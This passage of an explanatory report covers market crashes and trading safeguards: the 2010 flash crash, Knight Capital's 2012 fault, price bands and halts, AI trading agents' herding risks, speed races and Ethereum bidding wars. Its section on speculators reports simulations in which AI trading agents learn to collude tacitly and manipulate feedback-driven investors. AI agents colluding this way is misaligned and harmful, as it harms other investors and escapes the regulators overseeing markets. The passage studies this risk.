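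The researchers then compared each second's change in the fast traders' holdings with price changes in that second and the 20 before it. This relationship did not differ significantly between the fall and the previous three days, but the fall lasted only 808 seconds, so the test might have missed a modest change. The slower market makers' pattern did change, but they kept what they had bought until after the pause.

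The fast traders' normal behaviour may still have made things worse. On ordinary days they made 34% of the purchases that took up standing offers to sell, but 58% of the last such purchases before the price rose. They bought just before slower traders raised their prices, and did the same when selling before falls. This is one form of the race for speed on stock exchanges. It does little harm while plenty of orders are waiting, but when few buy orders are left, it uses up some of them. Shortly before the pause, the fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts while prices fell considerably further.

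An early version of the paper concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made prices more volatile. The published version is more cautious and draws no causal conclusions from the relationship between holdings and prices. The earlier conclusion still seems the better reading of the episode, because traders can amplify a fall in prices without changing how they trade.

In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded alone from London, with manipulating the E-mini by "spoofing", or placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) describes one of his programs, which placed four to six very large sell orders at least three or four price steps above the best offer, where they were visible but unlikely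 to trade. When the market moved, the program moved the orders with it, usually within half a second. Of the 19,888 orders it placed over about five years, only 90 traded even in part.

Many firms' programs compare the number of buy and sell orders and treat a surplus of sell orders as a sign that the price will fall. Sarao's orders therefore gave the same false signal to many agents at once. While his program was running, prices fell on average by slightly more than one step of 0.25 index points, and he could then buy more cheaply.

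Sarao admitted the allegations, and the CFTC lists 6 May 2010 among at least 12 days on which he succeeded in manipulating the price. According to the CFTC's complaint, his orders made up 20% to 29% of all visible E-mini sell orders during parts of that day. But he switched the program off at 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. His orders may well have discouraged buyers before then, but they cannot explain the hot-potato trading at 2:45. When a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention in January 2020, BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader's 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* described the extent of his contribution as still a matter of "considerable debate".

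### Knight Capital's faulty server

On 1 August 2012, a single firm caused a different kind of accident. Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, had installed new code in the preceding days on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician missed the eighth. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how that omission led to the accident.

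The eighth server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. It split each customer order into small pieces and sent them out until the order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed trades and did not retest Power Peg. The new code later reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When customers' orders arrived with that setting, seven servers processed them correctly, but the eighth kept sending out pieces because it could not detect that the orders were filled.

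In 45 minutes, Knight made four million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. In 37 of these stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight made over half the trades by volume. The firm lost more than $460 million.

Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. Engineers trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

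Other firms' programs traded with Knight throughout, some at better prices than usual and some at worse, but this did not set off a wider collapse, so the remedy was simple. The SEC thought the episode could have been prevented by a second technician's check of the installation, or by an automatic comparison of orders leaving the router with those entering it. Neither would have helped on 6 May 2010, because the fund company's program was selling what its owner wanted to sell. Preventing that kind of failure requires a rule for the whole market, or programs that respond to the state of the market.

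### Bands, halts and checks

US regulators and exchanges banned stub quotes within months of the flash crash. They also introduced temporary trading pauses for individual shares, which they began replacing in April 2013 with a system of price bands called Limit Up-Limit Down.

The band for a share is centred on its average price over the previous five minutes. It normally extends 5% either way for large companies' shares above $3, and 10% for most other shares. If a large company's shares have averaged $40, no exchange may execute a trade below $38 or above $42. If sellers are waiting at $38 and no buyer takes their offers within 15 seconds, all trading in the share stops for five minutes, then restarts with an auction. The rule applies on every exchange, so orders can't move from a market that has paused to one with hardly any buyers. The bands would have prevented the one-cent trades.

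Market-wide trading halts now depend on the S&P 500. Before 3:25 p.m., a fall of 7% from the previous day's close stops all share trading for 15 minutes, as does a fall of 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. In 2010, a halt required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and even that would not have stopped trading after 2:30 p.m. On 6 May 2010, the S&P 500 fell to about 8.6% below its previous close, which would have triggered a halt under the current rule.

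Pre-trade checks screen one firm's orders before they reach the market. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and orders whose price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. Each broker must review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

The rule was already in force when Knight's server malfunctioned. Knight checked orders before they reached its router, but the router itself was generating the extra orders. The SEC found that the rule required controls immediately before orders left for the market, and Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. A limit that only produces a report for staff does little to stop a program that can send thousands of orders a second.

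Controls that block only part of a mistaken order can also let large trades through. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who wanted to sell $58 million of shares mistakenly entered an order to sell $444 billion. According to Britain's financial regulators, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. Several European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes.

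The European Union goes further in regulating how firms build and run their trading programs. Its MiFID II directive has applied since January 2018, and a detailed regulation, RTS 6, sets out what algorithmic trading firms must do.

- They must test an algorithm before using it and after any substantial change, in an environment separate from live trading. They must also confirm that it works properly with each exchange's systems.
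- When they first deploy it, they must set limits on such things as the number of instruments and the value of orders.
- They must be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at once, on any or all exchanges. The regulation calls this a "kill functionality".
- They must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of an event.
- Every year they must test their systems with twice the highest number of messages they handled in the previous six months.

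These requirements address Knight's failures almost point by point. The kill function would have especially helped the engineers, who spent 45 minutes searching for a fault while the orders continued. The regulation also requires firms to check that an algorithm does not contribute to disorderly trading and can cope with stressed markets, which is closer to the problem of 2010. But a firm can test only its own algorithm. It can replay the prices of 6 May, but it cannot find out how competitors' current programs would respond to its orders, and responses of that kind turned the fund company's sale into a crash in 2010.

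### 24 August 2015

The price bands had their hardest early test on Monday 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares overnight. The S&P 500 dropped by about 5% soon after the opening, too little to trigger a market-wide halt. But the bands halted trading in 471 individual shares and funds a total of 1,278 times that day, according to the SEC's staff.

Exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and themselves trade on an exchange, were affected most. If a fund becomes cheaper than its holdings, specialist traders normally buy the fund and sell the holdings, which brings the two prices back together. That morning many shares opened late or stopped trading, so the specialists could not work out what the funds were worth or sell the holdings to protect themselves, and many stayed out of the market. One of the largest funds tracking the S&P 500 briefly traded about 26%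 below its previous close, while the index itself had fallen only about 5%.

The price bands then hindered the recovery. After a fund had traded at a very low price, its next band was centred near that price, so bids closer to the fund's true value hit the top of the band and triggered another halt. Each rule worked as designed for the security it covered, but a halt in one security deprived traders of information they needed to price others.

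The exchanges changed the bands over the next two years. If a share had not yet traded that day, they calculated its first band from the previous day's close rather than from early quotes, which were often unreliable. The original design had left the restart of trading partly to each exchange. Under the new rules, no exchange could resume trading in a halted share until its main exchange had reopened it, and the reopening auction allowed a wider range of prices if buyers and sellers remained far apart.

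### Whether halts calm trading

Halts may also cause some of the selling they are meant to stop. If traders expect a halt after a 7% fall, those who need to sell have reason to do so at 6%, before they lose the chance. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the argument for it in 1994. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Hui Chen and three co-authors modelled investors who trade to share risk and found that a halt threshold lowers prices and increases volatility, making the market more likely to reach the threshold.

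China's experience in January 2016 fits the theory. Its new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, the market hit both limits. On 7 January it hit both within half an hour of opening, reaching the second only a minute or two after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Chinese shares were already falling for other reasons, but the speed of the fall from 5% to 7% is hard to explain without a rush to sell before trading stopped for the day.

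The US halts fared better in March 2020, when the S&P 500 fell by 7% on four days at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic but never reached the 13% threshold during trading. A working group of exchanges and other firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and had calmed the market. Exchanges have an interest in that conclusion, and four days are a small sample. Still, the US thresholds are farther apart than China's, with gaps of six and seven percentage points, so traders returning from a first halt were not already close to losing access for the day.

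Evidence on pauses in individual shares is more mixed. In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath compared Nasdaq shares that paused under the rules introduced after the flash crash with similar episodes in which trading continued. Pauses tended to interrupt price trends and helped the market find a new price, but afterwards prices were more volatile and the gap between the best offers to buy and sell was wider. Proposals for halts aimed at AI trading agents face the same trade-off. The five-second pause of 2010 gave buyers time to return, and they did, but a pause does not guarantee that they will.

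## AI trading agents and market liquidity

The programs behind the flash crash followed rules that people had written. Some financial firms now use algorithms that learn from experience, and are testing language models that can analyze news, assess the market and choose trades. Regulators worry that such agents will all sell at once in a crisis, or stop buying when other investors most need buyers. So far, the evidence for these worries comes mainly from simulations.

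### How far AI agents trade

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her June 2026 speech *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) reported that financial institutions were beginning to deploy agents in trading and portfolio management. JPMorgan has tested agents that move money between stocks and bonds, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in LLRX's *AI In Finance and Banking, July 16, 2026*. The published results came from backtests, which replay past prices and so cannot show what happens when many agents sell together.

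Survey figures are higher but cover much more than trading. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* cites a Cambridge survey in which 52% of finance firms used AI agents for some purpose. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Saurabh Kohli, 2026) reports that 62% of 938 US investors surveyed in March 2026 used AI tools for investment decisions. Many of those users may only have asked a chatbot for advice.

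Breeden cited no market disruption caused by AI trading agents. The summary of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, links recent market swings to energy prices, worries about government debt and changing expectations of AI companies' earnings. It also says that hedge funds reducing their borrowing helped push up French bond yields. It mentions recent incidents in which AI agents proved hard to control, but does not connect them to these market moves.

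An agent's part in a disruption could be hard to detect. Trading records show which account placed an order, but not necessarily what kind of software chose it. Even sophisticated institutions can struggle to explain why an AI strategy behaved as it did under stress, according to an interest.co.nz article on AI and central banks.

### The official warnings

In trading, Breeden worried most that agents might respond alike to the same prompts or events and so amplify volatility in a crisis. She thought the danger would be greater if the agents had drifted from their original objectives. She suggested studying whether markets need safeguards similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a "market meltdown". She also raised the possibility of building public policy goals into agents' objectives.

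These were research questions, not proposed rules. The Bank is running simulations to learn which features of an agent's design cause herding, working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks.

The Bank of England has become more worried over time. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, according to Les Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By April 2026, Breeden's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* said the systemic risk from AI agents was likely to increase, potentially rapidly.

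In November, Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Agents can threaten liquidity just by withdrawing their offers to buy, without selling anything.

Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* summarised a May 2024 speech in which Hall discussed collusion and volatility. He was concerned about semi-autonomous "deep trading agents" that human traders might not fully understand, and warned that heads of trading would be held responsible if anything went wrong.

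Tobias Adrian, who leads the International Monetary Fund's work on capital markets, made a similar argument about herding in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (2026). He urged authorities to get a clearer view of the risks from synchronised trading strategies. According to an interest.co.nz article that appears to reprint his post, some AI-based funds adjust their holdings much faster than traditional ones, and future flash crashes may result less from coding errors than from many systems reacting in parallel to the same information. Such crashes would resemble the crash of 2010 more than Knight Capital's accident in 2012.

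The type of agent may matter as much as the number of agents. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared two types in simulated financial decisions. Q-learning agents, which estimate the value of each action by trial and error, coordinated closely but were prone to runs, in which investors rush to withdraw their money. Language models were less prone to runs, but their behaviour varied and was harder to predict.

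### A model of AI-advised investors

Kohli's paper, published in October 2026, models AI agents that manage savings for ordinary clients. Kohli calls these agents together the "agentic wealth layer".

On each simulated day, every client's agent checks the risk of its portfolio and trades if necessary. From time to time it also revises its view of 20 stocks and chooses a new mix. The agents' combined orders move prices, which affect the next day's risk checks. The agents are fixed programs, but Kohli based the similarity of their views on research with language models.

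A view has one component shared by all models, another specific to the model's provider and a third specific to the client. The average correlation between two clients' views is approximately

ρ = (1 − h) × [c + (1 − c) × H]

h is the share of the variation that comes from the client's circumstances, and c is the share of the remaining variation that is common to all providers. H measures how concentrated the providers are by summing their squared market shares, which is roughly the probability that two random clients use the same provider.

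Kohli sets h at 0.4, c at 0.48 and H at 0.66, which gives a correlation, ρ, of 0.49. With a very large number of clients, the effective number of independent investors is 1/ρ, or about two. The average view of a million clients therefore varies about as much as that of two people deciding independently. Even if hardly any clients shared a provider, the effective number would rise only to 3.5, because models from different companies are so similar.

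### What multiplies forced selling

In the model, agents' views mostly move money from one stock to another, so having few independent views is less likely to cause severe crashes than it might seem. For the whole market to fall, many agents must cut their total shareholdings at once, and three automatic features can make them do so.

- Half the agents have a volatility target. A client whose plan puts 60% of the portfolio in shares has a target of 12% a year. If the portfolio's measured volatility rises to 18%, the agent sells a third of the shares.
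- Three in ten have a drawdown rule, which halves a client's shareholdings once the portfolio has fallen more than 15% from its peak.
- Clients consult their agents more often after large market moves. The daily chance of a conversation is 10% after a flat day but 40% after a move twice the usual size, and the agents trade immediately.

Falling prices can cause sales that push prices down further. If each 1% fall causes enough automatic selling to lower prices by another κ%, an initial fall grows by a factor of 1/(1 − κ). When κ is 0.5, a 2% fall becomes 4%, and when κ is 0.8, it becomes 10%. This is the same arithmetic as in Jacobson's equation for a congested network. The value of κ rises with the agents' share of the market and the proportion of them that sell automatically when prices fall, and it decreases as liquidity increases.

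In this simple version, the price never stops falling once κ reaches 1. Kohli's full simulation did not reach that point because it uses the square-root law, an empirical regularity under which selling four times as much moves the price only twice as far. Each additional sale lowers the price by less, so the loop limits itself.

In Kohli's simulations, the agents caused the market to fall by at least 0.62% in the worst 1% of five-day periods when they held 1% of the market, 1.41% when they held 5% and 2.16% when they held 15%. These falls were about 1.5 to 2 times as large as those caused by traditional automated advisers that had the same views but reviewed each client once a month. The estimates are imprecise. At a 5% share, the ratio was 1.82 ± 0.79, based on only three simulated runs.

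Agents worsened losses most in fast crashes. When Kohli replayed the share prices of 2020 with agents holding 10% of the market, the fall from peak to trough deepened by 8.6 percentage points, from a baseline of 39.7%. In the longer crisis of 2008, the same agents made the trough about 1.5 percentage points shallower, because they sold early and began buying again before prices reached the bottom.

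Ordinary volatility hardly changed, from 19.5% a year without agents to 19.7% with agents holding 15% of the market, so a regulator who watched only volatility could miss the danger. A better warning sign in the model was how widely the agents' combined daily trading varied, adjusted for the market's volatility and liquidity. This measure explained 56% of the variation in later severe falls across simulated markets that Kohli had held back for testing, while concentration among providers explained none.

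### Remedies in the model

Kohli tested each remedy by running the same simulated market with and without it.

| Change | Effect on severe agent-driven falls |
|---|---|
| Ten model providers of equal size | 0% (±5) |
| More personalised views | +6% (±3) |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% (±4) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) |
| A cap on agents' trading when it is heavy | −35% (±4) |
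| Varied risk settings | −52% (±6) |
| Slower trades, the cap and varied settings together | −63% (±4) |

Making agents' opinions more diverse did not reduce the market-wide selling, because their opinions were not causing it. Strong random noise made matters worse, because agents traded their whole portfolios about eleven times a year instead of once, which cost their clients money.

Varied settings help because agents with identical rules all reach their limits at the same time. In a market where every agent had a volatility target, varied settings reduced severe falls by 65%. Slower trading reduced them by only 19%, since a general rise in volatility affects every agent however slowly it trades. With drawdown rules, slower trading reduced severe falls by 34%, while varied settings had no clear effect. Clients with different portfolios already reach the 15% threshold at different times,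 so spreading out the large sales that follow helps more.

The cap takes effect when agents' combined orders exceed 20% of a day's trading volume, and limits them to 10%. It was active on about 15% of days when used alone, but on fewer than 1% when used with the other two measures.

No single platform can calculate the agents' combined orders. Kohli suggests that platforms combine encrypted totals and add random noise to protect clients' privacy. The noise did not weaken the cap with ten million clients, but with 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, it triggered the cap on many ordinary days. Competing companies would also have to accept an operator with authority to collect the totals and restrict their trading.

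The combined remedy reduced severe falls by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions. Kohli also reports no measurable cost to clients, but this finding is weaker. Across the same tests, the estimated effect ranged from a loss equivalent to about 1% a year to a gain of 2.7%, and no estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero.

### Concentration among model providers

Concentration matters more when a provider makes a mistake. Kohli simulated five days in which agents became wrongly pessimistic, as they might after reading false news. The market fell by up to 1.05% when the error affected a provider used by 80% of agents, and by 0.19% when it affected one of ten equal providers. But if the error reached all providers through a common source, the market fell by more than 1.2% whether it had one dominant provider or ten equal ones.

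Kohli also argues that concentration among providers causes crowding, in which many clients buy or sell the same stocks, and that more diverse models would reduce it. The simulations only modestly support this. Replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones reduced measured crowding by 1%, which was within the margin of error, or by 5% when agents acted on stronger views. More personalised views reduced it by 10% and 15% respectively. The main argument for having many providers is therefore that it limits the damage from one provider's error.

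The finding that concentration does not worsen market-wide falls depends partly on how selling affects prices. When agents acted on strong views, severe falls were smaller with a single provider than with fully independent views, which Kohli attributes to the square-root law. When he instead made prices fall in proportion to sales, this difference largely disappeared, but concentration still did not make severe falls worse.

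### Calibrated and assumed inputs

Kohli took the underlying share prices from 20 large US companies between 1990 and 2022, and the square-root law from research on large trades. The providers' market shares come from worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5%, and are a rough substitute for the share of savings each provider's model might manage. The figure of 0.48 for what the models have in common comes from another study's simulation of language models trading a single asset.

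Other inputs are assumptions. The agents' market share is a scenario, because data on their trades "do not yet exist at scale". The main result depends on volatility targets and drawdown rules. Kohli cites research on these rules, but no count of how many AI-advised clients use them. Kohli also chose the baseline value of h and varied it in some tests.

The model represents other investors only through its price formula. It leaves out investors who would buy shares because they had become cheap, which could soften a crash, and investors who would sell ahead of the agents, which could deepen it. The model is therefore better evidence about which mechanisms to watch than about how large a real crash would be.

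### Speculators who coordinate without communicating

Wharton professors Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein have studied traders who might exploit such predictable selling. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), their research suggests that AI speculators with better information than others could coordinate to manipulate "positive-feedback investors". These investors buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Kohli's agents similarly sell when a fall triggers their risk rules.

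In 1990 J. Bradford De Long and three co-authors explained how speculators can profit from positive-feedback investors, who buy when prices rise. Suppose speculators start buying a share at $100 and push its price to $103. The rise attracts positive-feedback investors, who push the price to $108. The speculators sell to them, and the price later returns to $100. Several speculators acting together can start the rise even though one small speculator may be unable to.

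AI trading agents may not need to communicate to earn more than they would in a competitive market. In a 2025 working paper, Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated speculators that learned to trade by trial and error, and the speculators earned these higher profits without any agreement or messages. Some learned to trade cautiously and to punish aggressive trading, which they inferred from prices. Others became cautious because their algorithms gave up aggressive strategies too soon after losing money through bad luck, as did rivals that learned in the same way.

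Both kinds of caution make prices less informative, because speculators trade less on what they know. Regulators would struggle to prosecute the behaviour as a conspiracy, since there are no messages to discover. Digital Watch's *IMF calls for stronger AI regulation in global securities markets* reports that an IMF technical note also warns that trading agents may collude unintentionally. However, the working paper's results come from simulated markets, so they do not establish that real trading agents collude.

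### Added liquidity and existing safeguards

AI agents can also make markets more liquid. The article on interest.co.nz describes AI's effect on markets so far as evolutionary, and notes that AI can improve liquidity when it carries out trades. An agent that recognised a shortage of buyers could slow its sales, which the fund company's program did not do in 2010. Agents with different goals can also trade with one another, because one may want to buy when another needs to sell. Anand and colleagues found that language models behave in varied ways, which makes them harder to predict but may also make them less likely to all sell at the same time.

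Existing price bands, trading halts and brokers' checks apply to an order whether a person, a fixed program or a language model chose it. But they are better at catching extreme orders and prices than at catching the selling in Kohli's model, where thousands of clients' agents each make a modest, sensible sale. The model includes the US rule that halts trading after a 7% fall in one day, but most of the model's severe falls are only 1% or 2% over five days.

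A halt aimed only at AI agents would require exchanges to identify those agents' orders reliably. It would also remove the agents that were buying, much as firms' automatic shutdowns removed buyers in 2010.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) proposes dividing markets into segments so that a human fallback remains. He argues that AI agents can learn how people think, while people may be unable to anticipate the agents. A separate human market could keep working if the agents failed, but splitting traders between markets would leave fewer potential buyers in each.

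## Competition to be first on stock exchanges and blockchains

Agents sometimes compete for a place in a queue rather than a share of capacity. When a stock's value changes, many trading programs may try to accept the same out-of-date offer, and only the first to reach the exchange gets it. On blockchains, which are shared transaction records kept by many computers, bots compete for the earliest places in the next batch of transactions. Most agents in both cases are fixed programs. Their owners can keep spending more to get ahead of one another, even though only one can be first.

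### Why a tiny lead is worth so much

Stock exchanges generally process orders one at a time. If two orders offer the same price, the one that arrived first trades first. An offer becomes "stale" when news changes a share's value before the firm that made the offer can cancel it. If the price of S&P 500 futures jumps in Chicago, for example, traders around the world race to buy related shares and funds at their old prices. Economists call this latency arbitrage.

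*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) argues that the profits from trading first arise because exchanges process orders one at a time. These profits would exist even if every firm saw news at the same moment and had equally fast equipment.

Suppose five equally fast firms follow a share, and one of them is offering to sell 1,000 shares at £10.00. News arrives that makes each share worth £10.02. The seller tries to cancel its offer while the other four try to accept it. The exchange processes messages one at a time, and each firm has a one-in-five chance of being first. The seller therefore loses £20 in four cases out of five, or £16 on average. To cover such losses, it sets a wider gap between its buying and selling prices, so ordinary investors pay more to trade.

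Each of the four buyers gains £4 on average. If one of them buys equipment that makes it a microsecond faster than everyone else, it wins every time and gains £20. Its rivals then have reason to buy the same equipment. Once they all have it, each is back to a one-in-five chance of the same £20, and all of them have spent money on the equipment.

Spending on trading speed has been considerable. In *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, Romero (2015) describes a privately built $300 million cable that connected traders in Chicago and New York. Microwave links soon overtook it. Budish, Cramton and Shim found that price gaps between S&P 500 futures and a fund tracking the same index typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 but only 7 in 2011, while the profit from a typical gap hardly changed. They estimated that trading on these gaps was worth about $75 million a year.

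### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Ordinary trading records do not show races, because they omit the orders that arrived too late. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used records of every message that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. The data cover 43 trading days in 2015 and the shares of 350 large companies.

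The study counted a race when at least two traders acted on the same share at the same price, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed, all within a set time. That time averaged about 200 microseconds and never exceeded 500.

Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most commonly beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly later but was processed first because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in these companies' shares. One of six firms was the winner in 82% of races, and one of the same six was a loser in 87%.

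An average race was worth about £2, and the winner lost money in about a fifth of races, so this is not quite the riskless profit of the simple example. Race profits came to 0.0042% of the value of all trading, or 42p on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues calculated that eliminating such races could reduce investors' cost of trading, measured by the gap between buying and selling prices, by 17%. They estimated total race profits at about £60 million a year in Britain and, by extrapolation, $5 billion a year in the world's share markets.

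These estimates depend heavily on how close together two messages must be to count as a race.

| Definition of a race | Share of trading volume | Possible cut in trading costs |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more traders within 50 microseconds | 10% | 7% |
| Main definition | 21% | 17% |
| Two or more traders within 500 microseconds | 35% | 28% |
| Two or more traders within 3 milliseconds | 44% | 42% |

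A short time limit misses races between firms with different equipment, while a long one may include traders who were not racing. The worldwide figure is less certain still because it applies a pattern from one exchange to many others. It ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on the time limit, and it covers what firms could win without subtracting what they spent on speed.

Aquilina and colleagues think the cost is too small for ordinary households to worry about when saving for retirement. It is substantial for large investors, and the firms that profit from it have good reason to defend the present system.

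### Frequent batch auctions

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that exchanges collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. Within each period, it would not matter who arrived first.

Replacing continuous trading with auctions every tenth of a second weakens the race to be first. If one firm is 50 microseconds faster than another, it wins every race between them under continuous trading. With auctions, its lead matters only when news arrives so close to the deadline that its order gets in and its rival's does not. That window is 50 microseconds in every 100,000, so the lead matters for one piece of news in 2,000.

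The auction also makes firms compete on price. In the earlier example, the seller usually has time to cancel its offer. If it fails to, four buyers each want all 1,000 shares, which they know are worth £10.02. A buyer who bids £10.00 loses to one who bids £10.01, so competition pushes the price towards £10.02. Most of the £20 goes to the seller instead of the fastest buyer.

One objection is that a single exchange cannot easily make the change alone. Prices on its continuous rivals keep moving between auctions, and investors who want to trade immediately can go elsewhere. Traders who buy on one exchange and sell on another would also find it harder to complete both trades at once. Exchanges have little reason to switch, because they earn money by selling fast connections and data. Speed would also still give some advantage, since faster firms could wait for later news before sending their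 orders. Longer intervals between auctions reduce that advantage but make everyone wait longer to trade.

Experience with batch auctions has not settled the argument. Taiwan's main stock exchange matched orders every few seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. In Europe, the exchange operator Cboe runs auctions lasting up to a tenth of a second alongside continuous markets. Use of these auctions grew quickly in 2018, but new EU limits on trading in private venues took effect that year, so many traders may have switched to them for reasons unrelated to speed.

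### Speed bumps and message charges

A speed bump is a deliberate delay to incoming orders. IEX, which became a US stock exchange in 2016, uses a coil of cable to delay them by 350 microseconds. Every order waits equally long, so the fastest trader's order still arrives first. The delay mainly protects orders whose prices IEX adjusts automatically to follow the wider market, because IEX can update them before a faster trader's order reaches them.

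Other speed bumps delay orders that would trade at once but let firms cancel or change their offers immediately. If the delay is long enough, the seller in the earlier example always cancels in time and avoids its average loss of £16. But the seller can also withdraw offers that ordinary investors are trying to accept, for instance after seeing the first part of a large purchase on another exchange.

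Toronto's TSX Alpha adopted a delay of this kind, lasting one to three milliseconds, in 2015. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Haoming Chen et al., 2017) found that the delay helped fast firms offering shares on Alpha but raised trading costs elsewhere. A 2018 Bank of Canada study found no evidence that Alpha's redesign had affected trading costs across the market. Alpha also changed its fees when it introduced the delay, so the delay's own effect is hard to isolate. In 2020, US regulators rejected Cboe's proposal for a similar delay of up to four milliseconds.

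Charges on excessive messages have a weaker record. Italy's stock exchange introduced a fee in 2012 for firms that sent many orders for each completed trade, and Sylvain Friederich and Richard Payne found that liquidity then worsened. That same year, Canada's market regulator began charging firms by the number of messages they sent. Katya Malinova, Andreas Park and Ryan Riordan found that fast traders sent fewer messages afterwards, but the gap between buying and selling prices widened.

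The likely reason is that these charges fall on the wrong firms. A firm that offers to buy and sell all day must keep updating its prices, and most updates never lead to a trade. A firm that trades against an outdated offer may need only one message. A fee of a few pence would also do little to deter it from competing for a £2 prize.

### Bidding wars on Ethereum

Ethereum is a blockchain that runs programs as well as recording payments. The computing work each transaction requires is measured in units of "gas". In 2018 senders offered a price per unit of gas, and "miners" assembled transactions into a new block about every 15 seconds. Miners usually put the highest bidders first, so bots could get ahead by bidding more instead of using faster equipment.

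Many bots looked for price differences on decentralized exchanges, which are trading programs that run on the blockchain. A bot could buy and sell in one transaction that took effect only if every part succeeded, so a winning bot was guaranteed a gain. Waiting transactions were public, so rivals could see the opportunity and one another's bids. A bot could raise its bid by replacing its waiting transaction with a copy at a higher gas price. Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) called this contest a priority gas auction in *Flash Boys 2.0*.

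On 15 November 2018, two bots competed to fill an order that somebody had apparently mistyped. The order offered to buy a token for ten times its market price, and the mistake was worth about 0.79 ether (Ethereum's currency), or $267. In less than 14 seconds, one bot bid 42 times and the other 43 times to go first.

| Seconds since first bid | Bot | Gas price offered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | A | 25.10 |
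| 1.6 | B | 28.75 |
| 1.7 | A | 28.81 |
| 4.9 | A | 134.02 (winning bid) |
| 5.6 | B | 133.76 (losing bid) |
| 13.4 | A | 7,716.48 |
| 13.8 | B | 8,856.24 |

The miner used the bids made after about five seconds, so later bids had no effect. Bot A's transaction used 113,265 units of gas and cost about $5, leaving a profit of roughly $260. The block also included Bot B's failed transaction, which cost its owner about $1.50. If the miner had used A's last bid instead, the same transaction would have cost 0.87 ether, more than the prize.

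Most opportunities did not lead to a bidding war. Daian and colleagues monitored the network for nine months and found that auctions took place only every few hours. Even when bots bid against each other, winners kept most of the revenue on average, although many made almost nothing. The researchers suspected that bots were cooperating without an agreement, by raising their bids more slowly than they could have.

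The bidding also affected ordinary users, who had to offer more to get into the same blocks, while failed transactions took up space. Large payments for position could also threaten the blockchain, since a miner might earn more by rewriting recent blocks to capture past profits than by adding new ones. Daian and colleagues called the money that miners could make from their control over transactions "miner extractable value", or MEV. The M now usually stands for "maximal".

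### Moving the bids off the public network

In early 2021 Flashbots, a research organisation, began running a private channel through which bots could send bids directly to miners. Rivals could not see the bids, and losing transactions did not go into a block. In March 2021 bots sent more than four million bids, each for a package of one or more transactions, and miners included 5,423 of these packages in blocks. On the public network, far more of the losing bids would have cost their senders money and used block space that others wanted.

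Mining pools with over 97% of Ethereum's computing power adopted the software within five months, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on MEV. A pool could earn more by adopting it whether or not other pools did, much as Jacobson's slow start improved the transfers of a computer that used it.

Gas prices on the public network fell. *A Flash(bot) in the Pan* (2022) conjectures that they fell because the new channel had separated bots from ordinary users, so bidding wars between bots no longer raised everyone's fees.

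The bots did worse because they could no longer see rival bids. They offered more to be safe, so miners kept a larger part of the profit. The channel also handled 48% of "sandwich attacks", in which a bot buys just before a user's purchase and sells just after, leaving the user with a worse price. It favoured large operators, with two mining pools producing 90% of the blocks that used it. A private auction can therefore reduce wasted capacity while concentrating control over which trades go first.

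### Ethereum's base fee

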